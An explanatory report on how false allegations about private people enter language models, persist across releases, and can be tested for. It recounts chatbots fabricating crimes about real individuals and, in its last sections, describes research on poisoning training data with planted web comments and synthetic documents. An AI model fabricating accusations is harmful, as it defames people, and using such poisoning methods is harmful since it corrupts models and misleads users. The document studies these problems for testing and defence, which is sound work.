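# How false claims about private individuals persist across successive AI model releases

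## How language models come to say things about ordinary people

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on very large collections of text, most of it from the web, and offer them to the public as chatbots and search assistants. Some users ask them about other people, such as a job applicant, a landlord or a new colleague. Sometimes the answer includes a false allegation of wrongdoing, which may be one that a newspaper published and later withdrew.

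Companies replace their models every few months. A false answer might disappear with the next release (a model version that the company makes available to users), or it might turn up again. That depends a good deal on how a sentence about a person gets into a model.

Maureen Tilsby is a fictional school cook in the fictional town of Harnsey. The local newspaper falsely reports on its website that she stole £6,000 from the staff holiday fund, when the bank had actually credited the money to the wrong account. Two months later, the paper publishes a correction saying that the theft never happened and explaining the bank's mistake.

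### From a web page to a trained model

Once the article is online, it may be found by a crawler, a program that automatically visits web addresses and saves a copy of each page. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, and many developers also use Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a new archive of web pages about once a month. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers keep using older archives too, so the saved version of the article can remain in use after the newspaper has changed or deleted the page.

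Developers process such an archive before training a model on it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how this was done for a family of models whose data and code anyone can download. The team began with 104 Common Crawl archives, reaching to the end of 2024, which together held 252.6 billion documents. A first set of filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. None of these filters tests whether a page is true, and a tidy local news report would pass them all.

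The team then removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the pool. Next, the team grouped near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept only the copy in each group that the crawler had fetched most recently. In Tilsby's case, a corrected copy may replace the old one if the newspaper adds a line of correction at the foot of the article and the crawler fetches it again. But the uncorrected version may remain if another site has reposted it and the crawler fetched that copy last.

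About 9.7 billion documents remained. Ettinger and colleagues scored them for quality with a classifier, a small program that sorts text by its resemblance to examples. The good examples were mostly chat and question-and-answer text, so documents that explain things in a similar way score higher, whether or not they are accurate. In the team's illustrative schedule, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times in the training text.

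The team did screen a separate collection of academic PDFs for personal information. They removed documents that linked medical, employment or similar details to a named individual, unless the document was of a type meant for the public. This rule excludes bank statements but allows conference papers and, presumably, newspaper articles.

The text that remains after all this is the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. During pretraining, the model works through the text in tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If they include the Harnsey article, the model at some point predicts each token of the sentence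 about Tilsby and the holiday fund, and the adjustment to its weights makes that sentence slightly more probable.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues ran a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, including a lot of mathematics, code and question-and-answer pairs, much of it written by other models. They then post-trained the model on example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice problems with automatic rewards. Anthropic (2026) describes broadly the same process for its recent Claude models, with pretraining on large and diverse datasets followed by "substantial post-training". A school cook is unlikely to appear in the later stages, so nearly everything a finished model contains about her will have come from pretraining.

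### In the weights or on a fetched page

The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, which make some continuations of a question with Maureen Tilsby's name in it more probable than others. If "stole £6,000" is among the probable ones, the claim is in the weights. The weights contain no entry for her, so nobody can look up or delete the claim as they would a row in a database. In practice, people can find out whether it is there by asking the model without giving it any documents to read.

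Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each system gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. None had searched the web, so the answers came from the models' weights.

Many products now use retrieval, in which the system searches for web pages or documents when a user asks a question and copies text from the results into the model's input. The model then composes an answer from that text. A false claim about Tilsby can therefore come from a page that is still online, even if the weights contain nothing about her. Once the newspaper corrects the page and the search index updates, the next answer can draw on the corrected version. But a claim in the weights remains, whatever happens to the page, until the company changes the weights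 or replaces the model.

Companies also supply text of their own. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation. The passage concerned US export controls that had suspended access to some of the company's models. Those events happened after the training data ended, and according to the passage, Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Without the notice or search, the model would have no information about them.

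A single answer can mix all of these, and the user often cannot tell which part came from where. Testers who want to measure what is stored in a model's weights therefore turn search off. Anthropic did this when it asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects. The model gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones, because it declined less often.

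### How one release follows another

A company can make a new model by pretraining one from scratch or by training an earlier model further. An old claim can reach the new model either way.

Even models trained from scratch are trained largely on the same text as earlier ones. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in that month's archive came from addresses that the crawler had never visited before, and the other two thirds were return visits. Developers then combine many of these overlapping archives. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, starts from almost 100 of them. The English web text for *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French models, came from a collection that covers 99, and removing near-copies across all of them had cut that collection by 80%. Olmo 3's training data also included text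 that an earlier project had extracted, along with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. A page that a crawler saved years ago is therefore a candidate for every new model's training data unless a filter removes it.

Commercial developers disclose less, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, partly so that people can exercise their data protection rights (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl as a source, along with pages that the company's own crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026. It gives the total as more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists no earlier model on which Opus 5 depends. Google's *Public Summary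 of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is vaguer about sources, referring to "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" instead of naming datasets.

Google is clearer about which earlier model each release builds on. Gemini 3 Pro, which it put on the EU market in November 2025, was not a modification of any prior model, and every later member of the Gemini 3 Pro family builds on it. Each release comes with a model card, a short technical description. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* names Gemini 3 Pro as the base, and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* names 3 Flash. *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (all 2026) each name the previous Flash model. The six models span less than ten months, according to the dates in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of these documents. To find out what text Gemini 3.5 Flash learned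 from, a reader must follow a reference from its card to the 3 Flash card, and another from there to the 3 Pro card.

"Based on" is a loose phrase. It could mean further training of the same weights, or training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Either way a false claim in Gemini 3 Pro would have had a path into its successors without any of them meeting the original web page again. (Text that models write also finds its way into later training data, which is one reason to ask whether errors grow.)

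Each release has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The model may come out months later. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, ten months before its release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page, lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, 2026. Successive releases can also share a cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If the Harnsey paper had accused Tilsby in December 2025 and corrected itself in February 2026, all three models could have learned the accusation, but none could have learned of the correction.

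A model's training cutoff is the date of its newest training data, and much of the other data may be older. In Olmo 3's training data, the general web pages run to December 2024, the mathematical web pages to September 2024, the papers from one research archive to April 2023, and Wikipedia to March 2023. Anthropic likewise describes the Opus 5 data as many datasets with different cutoffs. For news, at least, outsiders can sometimes check the stated date. *Dated Data (2024)* measured how well various models predicted New York Times articles from successive months. The predictions got worse for articles from early 2020 onward, which is when those models' web data ended.

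### What is different about a private individual

A private individual is a person with no public role, about whom little reliable text exists online. Defamation law has its own criteria for separating private from public figures, but a model's behaviour depends on the amount and kind of text about a person.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on English Wikipedia alone and tested them on facts about subjects with Wikipedia entries. The models answered 7.4% of the questions correctly overall, and 66% of those where the subject and the answer often appeared together in the training text. Commercial models are far larger and no doubt recall more, but it would be surprising if they didn't still do better on facts that appear often in their training text. Unlike Tilsby, even the most obscure subject in that test had an encyclopedia entry.

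Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that post-training may not fix this, because the usual tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains. Most facts about a private person also follow no pattern. Accusations do follow patterns (for example, people who manage money are accused of stealing it), which may make false ones easier for a model to produce.

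Language models can also confuse people who share a name. To distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team, Gottesman and colleagues had to run extra software that linked each mention to an identifier in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. The models never saw those identifiers in training. Two women called Maureen Tilsby have no identifiers at all, and a model can attach one woman's conviction to the other. The same researchers found that models learn a fact better when the text names its subject outright. If that is true of private people as well as Wikipedia subjects, a model will learn more from an article that accuses Tilsby by name than from a correction about "a member of the kitchen staff".

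A politician or a large company has a press office to answer a false story, and reporters will print the answer, so the web soon contains plenty of text disputing the story. Tilsby has only a single correction in a local paper.

Suppose a model released this spring falsely tells a user that Maureen Tilsby stole £6,000 from a holiday fund. She complains, and the newspaper's correction is already online. The company releases a new model in the autumn and another the following spring. Do the new models repeat the claim with search switched off? If so, did they learn it from the same newspaper archive, inherit it from an earlier model, or make up a similar claim independently? Does the claim appear more often, or in firmer wording, with each release? And what could Tilsby, the company or a court do that would still be effective after the next release?

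## Four kinds of false claim, and what counts as persistence

Whether a false claim about Maureen Tilsby comes back in the next release depends partly on where the model got it. If it came from a page of the Harnsey newspaper, it can come back whenever a developer trains on that page again. If the model made it up, there is no such page to train on, and the next model may make up something different or nothing at all.

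### Where the claim comes from

The simplest case is a claim learned from false text. Suppose the newspaper never notices its mistake. A crawler saves the article, and a model trained on it accurately learns the newspaper's false claim that Tilsby stole £6,000.

In the original version of the story, the newspaper corrected itself after two months, so the model's claim comes from text that was later withdrawn. The sentence in the training data and its effect on the weights may be the same as if nobody had noticed the mistake. But a developer could look for the published correction, and without one a filter would have nothing to search for.

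A model can also attach a true claim to the wrong person. For example, it might say that one Maureen Tilsby has a conviction that belongs to another woman of the same name. This can also happen between people with different names, because the people who investigated a crime, reported on it or gave evidence are often named alongside it. In these cases the source is accurate, so there is nothing in it to correct.

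The model can also make the claim up. Its training data contains no accusation against anybody called Tilsby, but when a user asks about a cook who looks after a holiday fund, the model writes a plausible sentence saying that she steals from it. Researchers call plausible false statements hallucinations, and many also use the word for misattributed claims.

### Why models make up facts about people

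The best-known explanation of made-up claims is that models have a minimum error rate on facts that follow no pattern. A model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers it has never seen together, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday.

In training data made up of statements about birthdays, Einstein's would appear many times, some people's once (in an obituary, say), and most people's never. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question comes up exactly once. This share also estimates how likely the next question is to concern somebody missing from the data, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. By the same method, if one in five birds in a birdwatcher's log is the only one of its species there, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about one in five.

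When a person is missing from the data, the model has no reason to prefer any of the 365 possible dates. If it answers anyway, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. With a singleton rate of 20%, about 20% of questions concern missing people, and the model gets nearly all of those wrong. The birthdays it gets wrong need not be the ones that appear only once in the data.

The full theorem includes some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

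error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point and one and a half points, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 18%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method of training that does hardly any worse than the limit, so nobody could prove a much higher one for this setting.

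The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, by comparing the total probability it gives to its more confident answers with how often such answers occur in the training text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly, and its δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a simple rescaling of the probabilities would otherwise improve the model's predictions. Later training can raise it again. OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The limit therefore applies most directly to models that have only been pretrained.

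It also assumes training data without errors. Real data contain false articles like the one about Tilsby, so Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors.

It is less clear how much of this applies to accusations. An earlier version of the theorem, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assumed that every statement missing from the training data was equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues drop that assumption for science in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), because some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, discusses a weaker assumption that lets the probabilities differ by a limited factor. Accusations are not equally likely either. Most people have no criminal record, so a model with no information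 about Tilsby would usually be right to guess that she had none. The theorem also gives no information about a yes-or-no question such as "Has she been convicted of theft?", because E is then 1 and the limit falls below zero. It fits open questions better, such as "What is Maureen Tilsby known for?", because they have many wrong answers. Even there, it counts a wrong birthplace and a false conviction as one error each, so it cannot be used to calculate how often models falsely accuse people.

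Experiments show the basic relationship, at least in small models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. It rose only half as fast because calibration got worse at the same time. They then trained four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with details such as a birth date, home town, college and job, which is closer to the situation of a private individual. Again, the models made up less when fewer of the biographies appeared only once. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. Developers routinely do the opposite and remove duplicates,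 as the Olmo 3 team did. But the experiments didn't involve accusations or any model close to the size of today's.

Developers can in principle train a model to say that it doesn't know, but the usual tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. If a model is 30% sure of an answer that would earn one point, guessing is worth 0.3 points on average, while abstaining is usually worth nothing. A developer who trains for high scores will therefore end up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the test instructions and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess would lose six points on average and the model would score higher by abstaining.

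Some developers now test directly for false claims about private people. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an openly published family of models, describes tests in which the developers asked the models about private individuals and tried to get them to accept a lawsuit that had never happened. In the great majority of cases, the models refused, added disclaimers or gave answers that nobody could reasonably connect with a real person. They almost always rejected the lawsuit, except in a language with little training text. Results varied considerably between names and languages, so a reassuring answer about one person is weak evidence of how the models will answer about another.

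### Three people whom chatbots falsely accused

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he was a convicted murderer. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the privacy group that filed a complaint on his behalf.

noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that linked his name to a murder case. That counts against a false article, and against a namesake too, so the model most likely made the crime up. The true details are harder to explain. As the news site reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, an article about the false answer, Holmen had already asked about his brother in the same chat, and noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation. Earlier messages are part of a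 model's input, so some of the family details may have come from Holmen himself. Others may have been in the training data. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off and that the same falsehood had come up in other users' accounts, but it published no evidence for the second point.

The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce the claim, but by then ChatGPT was searching the web when users asked about a person. OpenAI said the complaint concerned an older version without this feature (Lomas, 2025, *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations*). noyb agrees that the false answers have stopped but warns that the claim may still be in the model. The journalists' attempt and OpenAI's statement don't settle whether it is, because an answer composed from web pages gives little information about the model's weights.

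Brian Hood was the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia when ChatGPT generated false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery, so his case bears on private people only by analogy. In 2005, as chief financial officer of a company that printed banknotes, he had discovered that it was bribing foreign officials, and he reported it. His constituents began telling him about ChatGPT's false claims in 2023, as Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune. Hood later told The Courier, a newspaper in his region, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs. Some paragraphs had every name, date and place right, but others falsely stated that he had spent 30 months in jail.

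The bribery happened and led to guilty pleas, so the model had attached a true story to the wrong person. This error required only text in which Brian Hood's name and the crime appeared together, not a second person with his name. The 30 months could be another man's sentence or an invention. If it was invented, the answer combined two kinds of error. Hood said that OpenAI then changed a newer version of ChatGPT to describe his role correctly, and made an older one return an error message to questions about his past. The error message is an output block, which stops the answer but leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is unclear how OpenAI corrected the newer version.

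Martin Bernklau reported on trials around the German city of Tübingen for many years. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself, and it falsely named him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered (The Register, *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered*, 2024). "They were all court cases I wrote about," he told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick (2024) in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*. When Bernklau then entered the name of a local judge, Copilot falsely presented the judge as the offender in a case the judge had ruled on a few weeks earlier. Two such errors, about people who did different jobs in the same courts, are more likely to come from a systematic mix-up of roles than from random invention.

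In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), computing lecturer Simon Thorne suggests that the model learned to associate Bernklau's name with words for crimes because his byline appeared on years of articles about crime. This is plausible, but Thorne did not test it. Copilot also searches the web, so the false association may have been in its weights, or Copilot may have misread his articles when it fetched them. The sources it cited don't help much to show which happened. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, they included videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem.

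The answers also kept changing. The false claims disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, they were back a few days later. Later still, Copilot told users that an AI system had wrongly accused Bernklau. Thorne thought Microsoft had prepared this reply, while the writer at The Decoder thought Copilot had drawn it from a German broadcaster's report on the affair. The second explanation seems more likely, because Perplexity, a search assistant from a different company, gave a similar answer based on the same report. Bernklau eventually found his name blocked altogether.

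### What counts as persistence

The false claims about Bernklau persisted in the everyday sense, because they came back a few days after Microsoft had removed them. That is very little time to train and release a new model, so a filter had probably stopped working or the search results had changed.

Persistence here means that two or more successive releases produce the same false claim about the same person from their weights. To establish that it is the same person, a tester needs more than a name, such as a town or an occupation. The wording can vary, but the accusation should match, preferably along with a detail that would be hard to guess. "Tilsby took £6,000 from the staff holiday fund" and "Tilsby stole her colleagues' holiday savings" are the same claim, but "Tilsby committed benefit fraud" is a different one.

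Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the claim began, or whether the later release learned it from the same old archive or inherited it from an earlier model. Even a made-up claim can persist if the company builds the next release on the same weights, or if people quote the false answer online and a later model learns from the quotation. Bernklau told The Register that he hesitated for a long time before going public because he knew publicity would spread the slander.

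Re-invention is easy to mistake for persistence. It occurs when a later release has not learned the old claim but makes up a new one about the same person. Independent inventions will often differ, but evidence from other fields suggests that models repeat one another's inventions surprisingly often. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of references to software components that do not exist, found that more than one model had produced 55% of the invented module names, probably because the models' training data had similar gaps. In *The Ghost Couple* (2026), a study of the names that models give to invented characters, Gemini models chose "Aris Thorne" 93% of the time, while GPT models had a weaker preference for "Elara Voss". In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual questions, two Claude models overlapped by 62% in the questions they got wrong, and two Grok models by 67%, although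 their wrong answers may have differed.

None of these experiments involved accusations against real people. But a model that tends to invent the same kind of character may also tend to invent the same kind of crime. Theft is an obvious crime to invent for someone who looks after money, so if two releases both falsely call Tilsby a thief, the cause may be only a shared stereotype. Coincidence is much less plausible if both also mention £6,000 and a holiday fund.

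Retrieval can also make a false claim appear to persist. Three successive releases may all repeat the accusation because each fetched the same uncorrected page. This is a real problem for Tilsby, but releasing a new model would not cause it or fix it.

### A test that anyone could run

Testing for persistence doesn't require access to a company's records. The tester turns off web search, memory and any other source of outside text, and starts a new conversation for every question, because earlier messages can influence the answer, as Holmen's may have. A developer interface is usually better for this than the public chatbot, where the company may add its own instructions and filters.

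The questions should be neutral, such as "Who is Maureen Tilsby of Harnsey?" or "What is Maureen Tilsby, the school cook, known for?" A question like "Why did Maureen Tilsby steal the money?" supplies the accusation and encourages the model to accept it. Several wordings are necessary because some errors depend on the phrasing. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes two versions of Meta's Llama 3 that made the same mistake on a medical question. One changed its answer when the question was reworded, and the other gave the same wrong answer each time. A false claim that survives rewording is more likely to be something the model learned, though a model can also guess consistently.

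Testers need to ask each question many times because models choose their words partly at random. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. A model can also repeat a learned claim only rarely. If a model accuses Tilsby in 3% of its answers, the accusation will be absent from all ten of ten answers about three times in four, and from all hundred of a hundred answers about one time in twenty.

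The tester then asks the same questions about a control, an invented person with a similar name, the same job and the same town. The tester should check that no real person has the name. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones, so an invented cook is a reasonable stand-in for a real cook who is absent from the training data. Several controls are better than one because *Apertus 1.5*'s results varied so much between names.

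Suppose a tester collects 500 answers about each woman from the spring release. Tilsby is accused of theft in 60 of hers, usually with a mention of the holiday fund. The invented cook is accused in four, never with a mention of the fund. The spring model has almost certainly learned something about Tilsby. If the autumn release gives similar results, the claim has persisted. But if the autumn answers accuse each woman of theft about five times and no longer mention the holiday fund, the model is probably making the accusations up, and the old claim has not persisted in any form the test can detect.

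Testers need to count refusals separately. If the autumn model refuses to discuss Tilsby but discusses the invented cook, the company may have blocked Tilsby's name, and the claim may or may not still be in the weights. If the weights are public, a tester can avoid this problem by measuring the probability the model assigns to the accusing sentence after each woman's name.

Companies also withdraw old releases, so someone has to test each one while it is available and keep the answers. A release whose training data end before the newspaper published its article is especially useful, because the article can't be the source of any claim it produces. If its output still includes the accusation against Tilsby, the accusation either came from another source or has no source at all.

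The last step is to search whatever training data are public. For a model like Olmo 3, the tester can search the training text itself for Tilsby's name. For most commercial models, the best substitute is to check whether Common Crawl saved the article, and in which months. Finding it there shows only that the model could have learned the claim. Not finding it is even weaker evidence, because companies also use their own crawlers and collections.

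## How repeated allegations are learned in training

A model may never repeat the Harnsey article's false claim about Tilsby, even if a tester finds the article in the model's training data. Whether the model repeats the claim depends largely on how many other pages make it. The wording of those pages, the plausibility of the accusation and the size of the model also matter.

### What one page does, and how it fades

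Training on the sentence about Tilsby makes it slightly more probable, but the next batches of text have nothing to do with Harnsey, and the weight updates from them partly undo the gain. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using texts about invented subjects. Each exposure to a fact made it more probable, and the gain then faded along a power law, quickly at first and more slowly later.

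Repetition works because these gains can add up. If another page with the same claim arrives before the first gain has faded, the model builds on what is left, but after a much longer gap little of the gain remains. Chang and colleagues call the longest useful gap the learnability threshold, and they suggest that models learn obscure facts badly because the gaps between mentions are longer than this. They also found that larger models gained more from each mention.

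Developers usually shuffle their training text, which scatters pages about the same event. In a training run of 100,000 steps, where each step processes one batch of text and adjusts the model once, 50 pages about Tilsby would appear about 2,000 steps apart on average, while 5,000 pages would appear about 20 steps apart.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights and mixed the answers to some standard test questions into its training text. Answers that appeared four times raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and answers that appeared 144 times raised it by 19 points. When another group of answers appeared only early in training, much of their effect faded, but those that had appeared 144 times still had a measurable effect at the end.

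A claim can also change as it fades, without disappearing. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on real Facebook posts that falsely said police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police said they had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. In each of three training runs, the researchers gave the model 12 requests for briefings, summaries and opinions about the fires. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of the 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13.

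A model that has learned the false story about Tilsby might likewise answer that she took £600, or just that she took money from her colleagues. A tester who searches the answers for "£6,000" would miss some of these.

A claim that a model has learned thoroughly may not fade at all. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about countries' capitals, then on text that didn't mention those countries. Answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Web text would rarely contain false statements in such a concentrated form. Still, when a company builds a release on earlier weights, new text about other subjects may not be enough to displace an old accusation.

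### How well frequency predicts recall

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, an older, openly published model with 7 billion weights. For each of 1,197 facts, they counted the documents in its training data that mentioned both the subject and the answer (France and Paris, for example). Across 12 languages, the logarithm of that count had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's chance of answering correctly, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Going from 10 documents to 100 therefore helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

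A cut-off of 108 documents best separated the English facts that the model recalled from those it did not, classifying 82% correctly. However, the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting recall for every fact would have been nearly as accurate. The cut-off is therefore not a reliable safe limit.

Gottesman and colleagues found that documents mentioning the subject and the answer together predicted recall better than documents mentioning the subject alone. Pages that link Tilsby to a theft therefore matter more than pages about school dinners that mention her. But frequency didn't fully determine what a model learned or remembered. In a given stretch of training, their largest model learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. The model may have only guessed some of the rare facts, since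 a fact counted as learned once the model answered one question about it correctly.

Model size also affects recall. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Size and the amount of training text on the topic together explained 60% of the differences in recall among 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families. A larger model might therefore learn a claim that was too rare for its smaller predecessor, even if both trained on the same pages. But in Gottesman and colleagues' much smaller models, extra size helped mainly with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and hardly at all with rarer ones.

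Frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways too, so experiments with invented facts give cleaner evidence about repetition. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They described each fact in many different documents and trained models with 360 million weights from scratch. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

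An Arabic training document had less than 1% of the effect of an English one on the models' English answers, and still only 5.9% in a model with 7 billion weights. A false story that spread only in Arabic might hardly appear in English answers, so a tester should ask in both languages. Judging by Liu and colleagues' results, knowledge probably carries over somewhat more between languages that share an alphabet.

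### Copies and rewordings

If 50 websites carry the same report, duplicate removal like the Olmo 3 team's will leave only one copy or a few. Most of the text that remains has been worded differently by different people, and a model also learns the most from this kind of text.

The likely reason is that a model can get better at predicting identical copies by learning one exact string of words, which a user's question may never call up. Fifty different accounts have little in common except Tilsby's name and the alleged theft, so an adjustment that improves predictions of all of them has to link the two.

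*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how the variety of training documents affects what a model learns from them. The researchers further trained Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B on documents that another model had written as if a false claim were true. Each run used 40,000 documents, which were either paraphrases of a single account or generated from many different prompts. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but a large difference in tasks that involved it only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs after training on a false baking temperature. By analogy, near-identical pages might be enough for a model to answer "Who is Maureen Tilsby?" with the false accusation. More varied pages would make it more likely that the model also advises against hiring her as a treasurer.

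Removing duplicates from training data misses many repeated passages. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a study of how often passages occur in training data, points out that a program looking for exact matches will count two copies as different if one has a curly quotation mark or a moved line break. Programs that look for near-copies catch such cases but not a story that somebody has retold. Bordt and Pawelczyk also made sure that none of 1,000 passages appeared word for word in the training data. The model could still complete 74.4% of them exactly, presumably because fragments and altered copies had stayed in.

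Some developers now have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, which can add new wordings of an old claim. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in a test that about two thirds of planted claims survived such rewriting (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*).

### Plausible accusations need fewer pages

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents and the plausibility of the claim. They used 24 false claims, ranging from invented recent news to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about each. The model usually began to favor the false version somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000 it did so consistently for the more plausible claims, while additional documents continued to strengthen the effect for the absurd ones. The probability the model assigned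 to the false version before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the training worked.

The documents' apparent authority made hardly any difference, whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. It helped when the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another. If web text works the same way, a hundred forum posts that agree about Tilsby could do as much harm as a hundred newspaper articles.

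An accusation against a private person is usually plausible, such as a claim that someone who looked after a holiday fund stole from it, and the training data may contain no other account of what happened to the money. A bizarre accusation would probably have to appear on more pages for a model to learn it.

Small differences in wording can determine which allegation a model learns. Tian and Rizoiu wrote versions of the bushfire posts that all correctly gave the number as 24. The claim that there had been arrests appeared in 58% of the model's answers when the posts described the 24 cases as "arrests for arson", and in none when they described charges over allegedly deliberate fires. Likewise, a model trained on text saying the school "questioned" Tilsby may answer quite differently from one trained on text saying the school "caught" her.

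### False text that someone plants

Somebody with a grudge against Tilsby could try to create the repetition on purpose, for example by posting comments under large numbers of web pages. Graf and colleagues simulated this without posting on real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive, replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the filters used to prepare Olmo 3's training data.

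About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages containing them then passed the filters. Planted comments would therefore get through both steps on 0.13% of all pages, or about 4% of pages that have comments. Duplicate removal made no difference because it compared whole documents, and two different articles aren't duplicates just because the same comment appears under both.

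Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments change a model by training models from scratch on text that included praise for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, comments making up 0.001% of the text raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7% of comparisons. After ordinary chat training, the gap between this model and one trained without the comments was only 2.3 percentage points.

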